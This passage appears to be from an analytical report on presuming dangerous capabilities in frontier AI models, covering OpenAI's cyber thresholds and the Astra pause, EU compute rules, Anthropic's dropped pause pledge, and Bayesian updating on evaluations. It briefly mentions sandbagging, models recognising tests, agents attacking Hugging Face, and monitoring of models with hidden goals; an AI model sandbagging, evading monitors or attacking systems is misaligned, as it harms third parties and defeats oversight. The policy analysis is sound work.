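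OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls the triggers for this presumption "canary thresholds". OpenAI had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It chose one test for each skill and treated failing any of them as evidence that a model was below High. If a model passed all three, OpenAI could no longer rule out that it was High, though the results didn't show that it was. This rule applies Righetti's argument about failed and passed tests to classifying models.

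GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, had done equally well on capture-the-flag challenges but had not been consistent enough. The newer model scored 90% on CVE-Bench, a test of breaking into web applications, and the older one scored 87%. The difference was larger on OpenAI's simulated networks, where the newer model completed 12 of 15 scenarios and the older one completed 8.

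A model completed a scenario if it succeeded in at least one of 16 attempts. Under this generous standard, a model with only a 5% chance of success per attempt would pass about 56% of the time. This made the test more likely to credit a model with an ability, as a conservative test should.

OpenAI lacked evidence about how GPT-5.3-Codex would perform against well-defended targets. Its test networks had no defences or monitoring comparable to those of a hardened target, and the model failed the scenario that most directly tested whether it could avoid detection. The model also solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, the security company Irregular's test of longer attacks. OpenAI still assumed that the model had the abilities these tests had not shown.

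OpenAI applies a similar default to individual answers. When it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as successes so that they don't lower the estimate of the model's ability. On one biology test, GPT-5.3-Codex refused or gave a deliberately limited answer to 8.3% of the questions. A model that answered 72% of the questions correctly and refused another 8.3% would score 80.3%, just above the 80% that OpenAI uses as an expert standard on the test.

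Because of the classification, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added a two-stage monitor, and penalized accounts that repeatedly broke the rules. People who often used the riskier functions had to verify their identity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* also describes sending suspicious traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that in March the company extended its High cyber safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time.

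OpenAI did not make the same assumption about automated AI research. It defined High capability in that area as matching a strong mid-career research engineer, and concluded from its tests that it could rule out this level for GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Presumptions by outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can also report that they can't rule a capability out, but they may have no power to act on that finding. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested 18 models from Chinese, American and European developers. It sorted risks into a green zone, where routine release is acceptable; a yellow zone, which calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release; and a red zone, which calls for halting development or release.

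For biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone. It said that stronger claims would require a more detailed analysis of how attackers might use the models. Under the laboratory's rules, a developer making the conservative assumption would have applied yellow-zone safeguards. But 13 of the 18 models had open weights, which anyone could already download. A developer can't add controls to copies that other people hold, so a conservative assumption about an open-weight model is useful mainly before its release.

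### GPT-6 Astra from August to September 2026

OpenAI's High level requires safeguards against misuse before a model's release. Its Critical level also requires them during development, so presuming that a model has reached this level can interrupt training, as happened with GPT-6 Astra.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. A model meets the Critical threshold if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working exploits for them. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a broad goal. OpenAI had preliminary test results from the previous few days and expert assessments, but had not finished evaluating the model.

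OpenAI introduced isolated test environments, stricter limits on network access and stronger protection for Astra's weights. It paused internal Astra work that didn't yet meet these requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place, as the company's framework required.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused and that monitoring used extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of that needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI also had a conservative default for the most serious alerts. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

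The presumption about Astra caused only part of the delay. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face, though Astra was not involved. According to Fortune (2026), the company learned of the attack only a week after it happened, and its changes included monitoring its agents more closely. OpenAI would probably have tightened its controls in August even if Astra had been a much weaker model.

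By 1 September, OpenAI had stronger evidence. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

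Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, 25 days after saying that it could not rule this out. The definition requires "many" such targets and the experts tested two, so the company still had to judge that the ability would extend to other systems.

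By then, many of the controls that Critical required during development were already in place. OpenAI had restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August, four days before it announced the classification. It didn't need to settle what Astra could do first, because the restart depended on the state of its safeguards.

For the release, OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and trained the model to resist jailbreaks more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra did not refuse the rest, OpenAI added classifiers, monitoring and stricter rules for accounts it considered risky.

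### The EU's presumption from training compute

Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider must then test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

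This rule applies without evidence that a model has a particular dangerous ability. A model with 100 billion parameters is below the compute threshold if trained on 10 trillion tokens and just above it if trained on 17 trillion. The total also includes compute used to improve the model before release, such as for fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data.

A provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the figure or learning that it will. Under Article 52, the provider can contest the presumption in the same notification by arguing that, exceptionally, its model doesn't pose systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties remain. As under Anthropic's policy, the developer has to argue for lighter treatment, but here a regulator decides whether the argument is good enough.

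This rebuttal may be easier than ruling out a dangerous capability. A provider that trained a large model inefficiently could show that the model scores far below the leading ones on a wide range of tests, but would find it much harder to show that no prompt or tool could make the model useful to an attacker.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute figure as subject to these duties if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent, including after a warning from its scientific panel. It can change the figure without new legislation, which matters because models below a fixed figure become more capable as training methods improve.

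California's Senate Bill 53 uses compute to determine which models it covers, rather than to presume what they can do. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

### Margins for retesting and early warning

Developers can use a presumption to decide how to treat an uncertain test result, but a model may become dangerous between tests. Margins are meant to prevent this. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy set a margin in terms of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. A developer that doubles its compute and makes its training twice as efficient has increased its effective compute fourfold.

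The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic aimed to set its warning level so that a model would need six times more effective compute to reach the dangerous level. If a model tested just below the warning level, its next test would come at four times the effective compute, and it would reach the dangerous level at about six times. Effective compute could therefore grow by another factor of about 1.5 while Anthropic ran the test before the model reached the dangerous level.

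METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers to adapt, similarly requires a full evaluation after a fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months. If effective compute grows tenfold in a year, a fourfold increase takes about seven months, so the six-month rule applies first. If it grows thirtyfold, the compute rule applies first, after about five months. The time rule also covers improvements made after the main training run, such as better tools and prompts, which the compute rule can miss.

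In 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that contained the fourfold rule. It now publishes its assessments in periodic risk reports, such as those from February and August. These reports can use evidence that compute doesn't capture, including staff surveys and the slope of a capabilities index. The assessments also depend more on the company's judgement, since nobody can check them against a single number.

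Google DeepMind builds a safety margin into its tests. Its framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Its early-warning tests have lower alert thresholds, meant to show when a model might reach a critical level before the next round of testing. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an alert threshold for cyberattacks without reaching the critical level, and Google responded by speeding up its work on safeguards.

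An alert should be set further below the dangerous level the faster models improve and the less often the developer tests them. Suppose the dangerous level is a score of 80, scores rise by 3 points a month, and the developer tests every four months. Scores can rise 12 points between tests, so the alert has to be at 68 or below. If better elicitation might add another 5 points, the alert should be at 63 or below. If the safeguards take time to build, it should be lower still.

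METR's template also has developers publish two scores for each capability. Developers are confident that a model scoring below the lower one isn't dangerous, and the higher one is their best estimate of what a dangerous model would score. If the scores are 60 and 80, the developer can't rule out the capability in a model that scores 70. The template then requires the developer to have safeguards in place or to halt development and release until they are ready.

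### Pachocki's proposed limit on prediction error

Presumptions and margins usually require someone to name the dangerous capability and find tests for it. Pachocki can't do this for the new abilities he expects as OpenAI's prediction error falls further. He therefore proposes, in his essay for OpenAI, that developers commit not to cross an agreed limit, based on perplexity (a measure of prediction error) and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor their models better.

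His example of the necessary progress is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. He expects current methods of auditing alignment to become less reliable as models improve and more often recognise that they are being tested or trained. After meeting the condition for the first limit, developers would agree on another. He also wants developers to set common standards for testing such models, and for challenging the safety arguments behind them, before the models are first used.

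Pachocki doesn't say what the first limit should be. If OpenAI's prediction error kept falling at its 2026 rate, a limit of 0.68 instead of 0.70 would allow the company less than seven extra weeks of progress, compared with about eleven months at the earlier, slower rate. Other companies would need an equivalent limit measured on shared data.

The condition for going further is just as unclear. A developer might claim that its new system is a successor to today's monitors because it catches 90% of planted misconduct, while a critic might insist on 99.9%, or on tests with misconduct that nobody planted. Pachocki doesn't specify who would settle such a dispute, what would happen to a company that crossed the limit anyway, or whether a company at the limit could keep improving its models through post-training. The last omission is important because GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4 at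 a similar prediction error.

OpenAI's hold on its largest training run in August was similar, since the run could not start until the company had met new safety and security requirements. But OpenAI wrote those requirements and decided for itself when it had met them. Competing companies probably wouldn't trust one another to do the same, so a shared limit would need a condition that outsiders could check.

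## Arguments for and against assuming a capability is present

If a developer treats a model as dangerous before anyone has shown that it is, the developer may pay for safeguards it doesn't need, and users lose some of the model's usefulness. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely the capability is, how much harm it could do, how much the safeguards cost, and how well they work.

### A decision rule

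Let *p* be the probability that the model has the capability, and *L* the expected harm if it does and the developer adds no safeguards. (If there is a one in ten chance that someone would use the capability to do harm of 10,000, *L* is 1,000.) The safeguards cost *c* and remove a fraction *r* of the harm. The expected loss is *pL* without safeguards and *c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L* with them, so they are worth having when

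*p* > *c* ÷ (*rL*)

Suppose the safeguards cost 10, the harm is 1,000 and the safeguards would prevent half of it. Then they are worth having if the probability that the capability is present is above 10 ÷ 500, or 2%. The table shows how this threshold moves when one input changes at a time.

| Change to the example | Probability above which safeguards are worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Cost rises to 100 | 20% |
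| Harm rises to 10,000 | 0.2% |
| Harm falls to 100 | 20% |
| Safeguards remove 90% of the harm | 1.1% |
| Safeguards remove 5% of the harm | 20% |
| Safeguards remove 1% of the harm | 100%, so never |

A developer that puts the probability at 5% thinks the model very probably lacks the capability, but should still add the safeguards, because they cost 10 and prevent an expected loss of 25. If it did this for 20 such models, it would expect 19 of the precautions to be unnecessary, and it would have spent 200 to avoid an expected loss of 500. A long record of unneeded safeguards is therefore weak evidence that a developer has been too cautious.

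We can also work out how good a test has to be to change the decision. Suppose the developer starts with a 10% probability that the model has the capability, and the model fails a test that a capable model would fail 40% of the time. The probability falls only to about 4%, so the developer keeps the safeguards. To bring it below 2%, the test would have to be one that more than about 82% of capable models pass.

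The inputs are hard to estimate. Reasonable estimates of the harm from an engineered epidemic could differ by a factor of 100, and the resulting thresholds would differ by the same factor. The threshold also depends on whose losses count. The developer pays for the safeguards, but most of the harm would fall on other people. If the developer would suffer only 5% of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, its own *L* is 50 and it has no financial reason to act until the probability reaches 40%.

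### The case for the default

The strongest argument for caution is that overestimating a capability is much easier to correct than underestimating it. A developer can remove unnecessary safeguards next month, but it can't recall stolen weights or undo an epidemic. People who think AI could cause human extinction take this further, arguing that even a small probability of permanent loss justifies delaying AI's benefits by a few years.

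This reasoning would justify almost any precaution against a large enough harm. If *L* in the example were 10 million, safeguards would be worthwhile above a probability of 0.0002%, and nobody could show that the probability was lower than that even for a weak model. In practice, developers have needed some specific evidence before presuming a capability, such as Claude Opus 4's improvement over a model that Anthropic had already cleared.

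Tests also tend to understate what models can do, because of poor elicitation and possibly sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that protections must cover more than the abilities testers have demonstrated, though nobody can say how much more. They add that evaluators test only for the dangers they have thought of. For example, a language model also trained on genetic data might recognise biological threats that people would miss.

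Substitute tasks can also overstate a danger. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, models helped novices far less than written biology tests had suggested. An evaluator who adds a margin for better elicitation should also allow for the difference between answering questions and growing a virus.

A further argument is that laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish, as Anthropic (2026) observed when announcing a new safety policy. A developer that waited for such a study would always be judging its newest model by evidence about an older one. If the older model gave novices no measurable help, that offers some reassurance about a slightly better successor. The reassurance weakens with each release, so the developer needs a default assumption until the next study.

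The last argument is that developers should carry the burden of proof because they have the model, the version without safety training, the staff who built it and far more money than outside evaluators. If outsiders had to prove that a model was dangerous, a developer could benefit from limiting their access or running few tests of its own. If the model is presumed dangerous, missing evidence counts against the developer, which could have supplied it. Drug companies in the United States already carry a similar burden, since they have to run trials and submit the results to the regulator before they can sell a medicine.

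Critics reply that nobody knows what a proof of safety would look like for an AI model, so requiring one would amount to a ban. This is a good objection to requiring proof, but a regulator could ask for strong evidence instead. Critics also point out that drug regulators have kept useful medicines from patients. A regulator gets more blame for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a helpful one, and an AI regulator would probably face the same pressure.

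Another problem is that a developer with the burden of proof writes the case for its own model. In *Safety Cases*, a study of how developers could argue that their systems are safe, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) warn that such arguments can omit important dangers without the evaluators noticing. They cite an inquiry into the crash of an RAF Nimrod aircraft, which recommended replacing safety cases with "risk cases" that focus on what could go wrong. For AI, they propose that independent experts write a risk case to accompany the developer's safety case, and that the two sides debate before the regulator decides. The developer would still have to supply the evidence, but the experts would look for flaws in it.

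### The case against the default

Safeguards hinder legitimate users, who vastly outnumber attackers. Suppose one biology request in 100,000 comes from an attacker, and a classifier wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate requests. For every attacker's request it receives, it will block about 1,000 legitimate ones, including some from people developing vaccines or treating patients. In cybersecurity, the same skill can be used for attack and defence. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers this typical of what AI is uncovering across the industry. An organisation without access to such a model will take longer to find its own flaws.

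These losses belong in *c*, along with any other safety work that staff could have done instead. A developer can reduce them by blocking a narrower range of requests and exempting vetted users, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. Anthropic later judged that the cost of those safeguards to its business was reasonable. That judgment doesn't cover the losses to researchers whose questions were blocked, which would be worth measuring.

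A deeper objection is that no test could overturn some defaults. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluations can't establish an upper limit on what a model can do. If they are right, a rule that applies "until testing rules the capability out" would never end, and calling it a presumption would be misleading. Anthropic's experience with biology lends this some support. By February 2026, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either, and a long laboratory trial left the question open.

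Under the decision rule, however, a developer only needs to bring the probability that the model has the capability below 2%, or whatever threshold the rule gives. A good enough test can do that without ruling the capability out with certainty or establishing an absolute upper limit on the model's ability. To keep a presumption from becoming permanent by accident, the developer could say in advance which results would lead it to remove the safeguards. If it can't think of any, it should defend the safeguards as a fixed rule and explain why their benefits outweigh their drawbacks.

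False alarms can also reduce trust. If a developer gives each of five models a 5% chance of having a dangerous capability, and the chances are independent, there is a 77% chance that none of them has it. In that case, the public will have heard five warnings without seeing a disaster, and may ignore the sixth. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but found that it could make only a weak case to them when it was unsure whether it had reached one.

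Defenders of precaution can reply that the safeguards may be the reason nothing happened. That is sometimes true, but they could say the same if there had never been any danger. Developers would be more convincing if they gave a probability with each warning. If a developer gave each of 40 models a 5% chance of having a dangerous capability, and later studies found that about two had it, the developer's estimates would have been accurate even though about 38 of the models lacked it.

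Finally, a developer may benefit from saying that its model could be dangerous, because customers and investors may infer that the model is powerful. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay. This is weak evidence of a motive, since share prices move for many reasons. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying that setbacks in launching models had led to "costly delays". A warning is more credible when the developer gives up something, such as months of sales, because of it, and when outsiders can examine the evidence.

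### Intermediate positions

Developers can use different defaults for different dangers. Clymer and colleagues recommend tolerating only lower probabilities for worse outcomes, and cite aviation regulators, who use a grid with five levels of severity and five of likelihood. A likelihood that is acceptable for minor damage can be unacceptable when many people could die. This follows from the decision rule, in which ten times the harm lowers the required probability to a tenth.

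To do this, developers would have to say how much risk they accept, and few have come close. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety policies on 65 criteria taken from high-risk industries. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. The policies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, so two companies could both promise to keep risk acceptable and mean probabilities that differ a thousandfold.

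A default assumption can also have a time limit. Clymer and colleagues suggest approving an AI system for a limited period, after which the developer must have it reassessed, as happens with licences in other industries. Auditors would keep checking whether the original argument still held, and the developer would lose its approval early if, for instance, users found new ways around the safeguards. A time limit suits AI models because better tools can make an old model more capable.

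A presumption of danger could expire in the same way, with safeguards lapsing after a year unless the developer or regulator gives new reasons for them. This would keep defaults that nobody can overturn from lasting indefinitely, and it sometimes makes sense. For example, once attackers can download an equally capable model with no safeguards, protecting the original may prevent only 5% of the harm instead of half, which raises the probability of danger needed to justify the safeguards from 2% to 20%. But safeguards against a biological weapon could also lapse because nobody had paid for a new study. For the most severe harms, it seems safer to let the permission expire and keep the presumption.

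Publishing a best estimate alongside the cautious action also helps. When a company says it "cannot rule out" a capability, readers can't tell whether it means a 3% chance or a 90% chance. It would be clearer to say that the company puts the probability at 5% and is adding safeguards because it considers them worthwhile above 2%. Readers could then dispute either number, and they wouldn't mistake the safeguards for a claim that the model was dangerous.

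Anthropic's policy required it to write a detailed case about the risk of misaligned behaviour once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. In a note on 10 February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but admitted that this was getting harder to establish and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It published a sabotage risk report on the model anyway. Readers could see both the estimate and the precaution, but the note gave no probability, so they couldn't tell whether Anthropic was 60% or 95% sure.

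### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

All of this assumes that a developer can bear the consequences of its own caution. Anthropic had promised not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm until it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. On 24 February 2026, it replaced the policy containing this promise with one that omitted it. Firstpost reports that the company attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

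The pledge had always included an exception in a footnote, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection.

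Anthropic's main reason for the change was that one company can't keep the overall risk low by itself. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July edition of the new policy, argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models.

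Suppose a pause means a loss of 200 and the harm is 1,000. If competitors carry on and the pause prevents only 5% of the harm, it would be worthwhile under the decision rule only above a probability of 400%, which is impossible. If every developer paused and together they prevented half the harm, pausing would be worthwhile for each of them above 40%. If the harm were 100,000, even the lone pause would be worthwhile above 4%. People who expect AI to cause a much worse catastrophe can therefore accept Anthropic's reasoning about competitors and still think it should have kept the pledge.

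Anthropic also doubted that it could meet its own higher standards. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND found that protecting a model against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require government help. Anthropic could have redefined the standards to make them easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

Williams and Freund add that the pledge gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. This is a serious problem for anyone relying on a developer's estimates. If finding a model "probably dangerous" could halt the whole company, everyone involved will be under pressure to reach a different conclusion. Their estimate might be more honest if the consequence were milder.

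The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse regardless of what others do, so the presumption it made for Opus 4 remains in place. It will also publish nonbinding safety goals alongside its risk reports. It still promises to delay development in two situations involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, but it hasn't yet matched them. Judging whether either situation applies requires knowledge of other companies' secret work, which Anthropic accepts it will often lack.

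Many critics saw the change as a broken promise. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. They also think a report describing an unacceptable risk and then justifying going ahead wouldn't signal danger as credibly as a pause would have.

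They nevertheless came to see the change more favourably, because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause and preferred an open admission to a promise it would break or avoid through a footnote. This is persuasive as far as honesty goes. But Anthropic had let people believe the pledge was binding, and a company that has done this once will find it harder to convince anyone next time.

Stelling and colleagues had identified a problem with judging risk against competitors before Anthropic's change. If each of ten companies argues that it adds only a little to the risk the other nine already pose, all ten can go ahead, and the total risk may exceed what any of them would have accepted alone.

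### Whether companies can meet a stronger standard

Some supporters of strong defaults hoped these defaults would lead companies to produce high-assurance safety cases. Clymer and colleagues define a safety case as an argument that the probability of an AI system causing a catastrophe during a set period is below some limit, such as 0.1%. There is a good argument that companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance cases for systems that outperform top human experts, at least if they build those systems within a few years.

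A developer that assumed a capability was present would need security against the most capable governments, which RAND considers out of reach for now. It would also need to show that the system wasn't hiding harmful goals. Suppose its tests left a 3% chance that the system was, and that such a system would cause a catastrophe unless something stopped it. To bring the risk of catastrophe below 0.1%, monitoring and other controls would have to stop more than 29 out of 30 such systems, and the developer would need strong evidence that they could. Clymer and colleagues examined 16 kinds of argument that a developer might use, and none was practical, strong and also suitable for very powerful systems.

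A company that couldn't make the case would have to stop, perhaps for years, and would probably lose its place among the leading developers. Its managers might sincerely believe the world is safer with their company in front. Managers of less careful companies may believe the same about theirs, so the belief isn't much of a safeguard.

Shorter delays do seem possible. In November 2026, nine months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic postponed the early training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports that no incident prompted the delay, and that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. According to Scripps News, Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and introduced a 14-day wait before using newly trained ones for AI research. Amodei considers six weeks substantial when the leading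 American companies are often only a few months apart, but a high-assurance safety case would probably take far longer.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. He hopes Anthropic can influence other companies by showing that responsible practices work. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic is also racing to build more powerful AI, which encourages others to race, and that even its best practices are badly inadequate.

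Amodei also wants legislation that would require companies to assess the risks of new frontier models before training them or using them internally, and would let regulators block models whose risks were unacceptable. It would put more of the burden of proof on every developer it covered, so a careful company wouldn't fall behind domestic rivals by complying, but it wouldn't bind developers abroad. Amodei puts Chinese models six to 12 months behind American ones, so a law that delayed American models by a few weeks would probably preserve most of that lead, while one that demanded years of evidence could eliminate it.

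## Revising an estimate when better measurements arrive

A developer that adds safeguards because of a 5% chance of a dangerous capability will usually learn more within months. Researchers may finish a laboratory study, find mistakes in a benchmark, or see a model do something that nobody had thought to test. The developer then has to decide how far to move its estimate. It could easily count the same evidence twice, or wrongly apply a result about last year's model to this year's.

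### Bayes' rule in odds form

The standard method for revising a probability is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a test result favours one possibility over the other:

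likelihood ratio = *P*(result if the model has the capability) ÷ *P*(result if it doesn't)

Suppose 80% of models that could help a novice grow a virus would pass a written virology test, and 20% of models that couldn't help would pass too. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 4. It changes odds of 1 to 9 into 4 to 9, which raises the probability that the model could help from 10% to 31%. As a test saturates, a pass becomes less informative. If 99% of capable models and 90% of incapable ones pass, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.1. A failure would still cut the odds to a tenth, provided the model was trying.

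Additional tests often add less evidence than they seem to. Suppose the model passes two more written virology tests, each of which would have a likelihood ratio of 4 by itself. If the three tests' errors are unrelated, the evaluator can multiply the ratios to get 64, which would raise the probability from 10% to 88%. But if models can answer all three tests from memorised textbooks, most incapable models that pass the first will pass the others as well. The evaluator therefore needs the likelihood ratio for each later test among models that have passed the earlier ones. If 95% of capable models and 90% of incapable ones in that group pass each later test, the ratio is about 1.06, and the three passes together raise the probability only to 33%.

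This kind of overlap is probably common, given the systematic errors that Jo and Wilson describe. Benchmark writers usually phrase each question in only one way, so a model that happens to do well with that style can gain an advantage on several tests.

### A worked example from the biology trial

Hong and colleagues ran a trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with and without AI models, and the results provide enough information for a full calculation. Their pooled analysis estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with models as without, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Suppose an evaluator wants to compare the possibility that the models tripled novices' success rate with the possibility that they made no difference.

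Taking natural logarithms makes doubling and halving equally far from no effect. The ends of the interval become −0.301 and 0.963. If the uncertainty is roughly normally distributed on this scale, a 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so one standard deviation is 1.264 ÷ 3.92, or 0.3225. The estimate, ln 1.4, is 1.043 standard deviations above no effect (ln 1, which is 0) and 2.363 below a tripling (ln 3).

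The height of a normal curve at *z* standard deviations from its centre is proportional to *e* raised to the power −*z*²/2, which is 0.58 for no effect and 0.061 for a tripling. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 9.5 to 1 against a tripling. An evaluator who had considered the two possibilities equally likely would now give a tripling a probability of about 10%. One who had started at 80% would end at about 30%, and one who had started at 20% would end at about 3%. If safeguards are worthwhile above a probability of 2%, as in the earlier example, all three should keep them.

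The calculation is approximate. Using 1.42, the figure Hong and colleagues report before rounding, lowers the ratio to about 8 to 1. They also did the pooled analysis after seeing the data, and their interval already reflects the starting assumptions of their statistical model. Success rates also can't triple on easy tasks. More than half of the internet group grew cells successfully, for example, so even a perfect model could have raised that rate by a factor of only 1.8. A tripling is possible only on the harder tasks, where few people succeeded and there is little data.

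The result also depends heavily on which possibilities the evaluator compares. On a logarithmic scale, 1.4 is almost exactly halfway between no effect and a doubling, so the trial provides almost no evidence for one over the other. If no effect, a doubling and a tripling each start with a probability of one third, the trial changes those probabilities to about 49%, 46% and 5%. An evaluator who reported only the comparison between no effect and a tripling could give the impression that the models probably didn't help, even though a doubling remains nearly as likely as no effect.

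An evaluator might also count evidence from this trial twice. Its main outcome was completion of the three core tasks, where the ratio of success rates was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The same calculation gives about 10 to 1 against a tripling. Multiplying this by 9.5 would give 95 to 1 and reduce an even chance to about 1%. But both figures come from the same people doing the same experiments, and the pooled analysis already includes the core tasks.

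### Combining a direct measurement with earlier beliefs

A laboratory trial deserves more weight than a written test because inferring the capability from its result takes fewer assumptions, but that is no reason to discard the other evidence. When two estimates have independent errors, the usual way to combine them is to weight each by 1 ÷ (standard deviation)².

The forecasts that experts and superforecasters made for the core tasks implied a ratio of 2.25 (27% ÷ 12%). After the trial, the pooled analysis put the ratio for those tasks at 1.32. If the evaluator gives the forecast twice the standard deviation of the trial's estimate, the forecast receives 20% of the weight and the trial 80%. On the logarithmic scale the combined estimate is

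0.8 × ln 1.32 + 0.2 × ln 2.25 = 0.384

which converts back to about 1.47. The forecast still has some influence because only nine people completed the core tasks. If hundreds had done so, it would hardly matter. There is also a case for giving it less weight from the start, since Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of such experiments.

### Applying an old result to a newer model

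Most participants' work in the trial took place with models released before July 2025. An evaluator in mid-2026 would want to know about a model released a year later, and has to allow for how much the effect might have changed in between. Independent uncertainties add as squares:

total SD² = (SD of the trial's estimate)² + (SD of the change since then)²

Suppose the evaluator thinks a newer model's effect on novices could differ from the old one's by up to a factor of three in either direction. Treating that as a 95% range gives the change a standard deviation of about 0.56. The total standard deviation is about 0.65, twice the original. Doubling the standard deviation divides the logarithm of the likelihood ratio by four, so the ratio falls from 9.5 to about 1.75.

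| Assumption about the newer model | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a tripling, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Same effect as in the trial, no added uncertainty | 9.5 to 1 against | 10% |
| Same effect expected, standard deviation doubled | 1.75 to 1 against | 36% |
| Effect expected to be 1.25 times as large, standard deviation doubled | About even | 50% |
| Effect expected to be twice as large, standard deviation doubled | 3.6 to 1 in favour | 78% |

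The last two rows show that adding uncertainty isn't always enough. If newer models are generally better, the evaluator should also move the centre of the estimate. A fairly modest improvement makes the old trial useless for choosing between no effect and a tripling.

Hong and colleagues give reasons to expect some change. Developers have built biology-specific systems that make fewer mistakes with genetic sequences, and software could guide novices through laboratory work. The models available also changed during the trial. Participants gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. The estimate therefore applies to the mix of models participants used that summer, and only loosely to any one of them.

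### When the model changed, and when the test did

A published estimate can change because the model is different, because evaluators changed the test, or because the test was wrong all along, and each cause calls for a different response.

If the model has changed, the old estimate may still be correct for the old model. The evaluator should keep it and make a new estimate for the changed model, starting from the old result but adding uncertainty. This applies to updates as well as new releases. AISI found that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview solved a cyber range that the first version couldn't. CSIS recommends that government agencies require reassessment after material changes in a model's performance.

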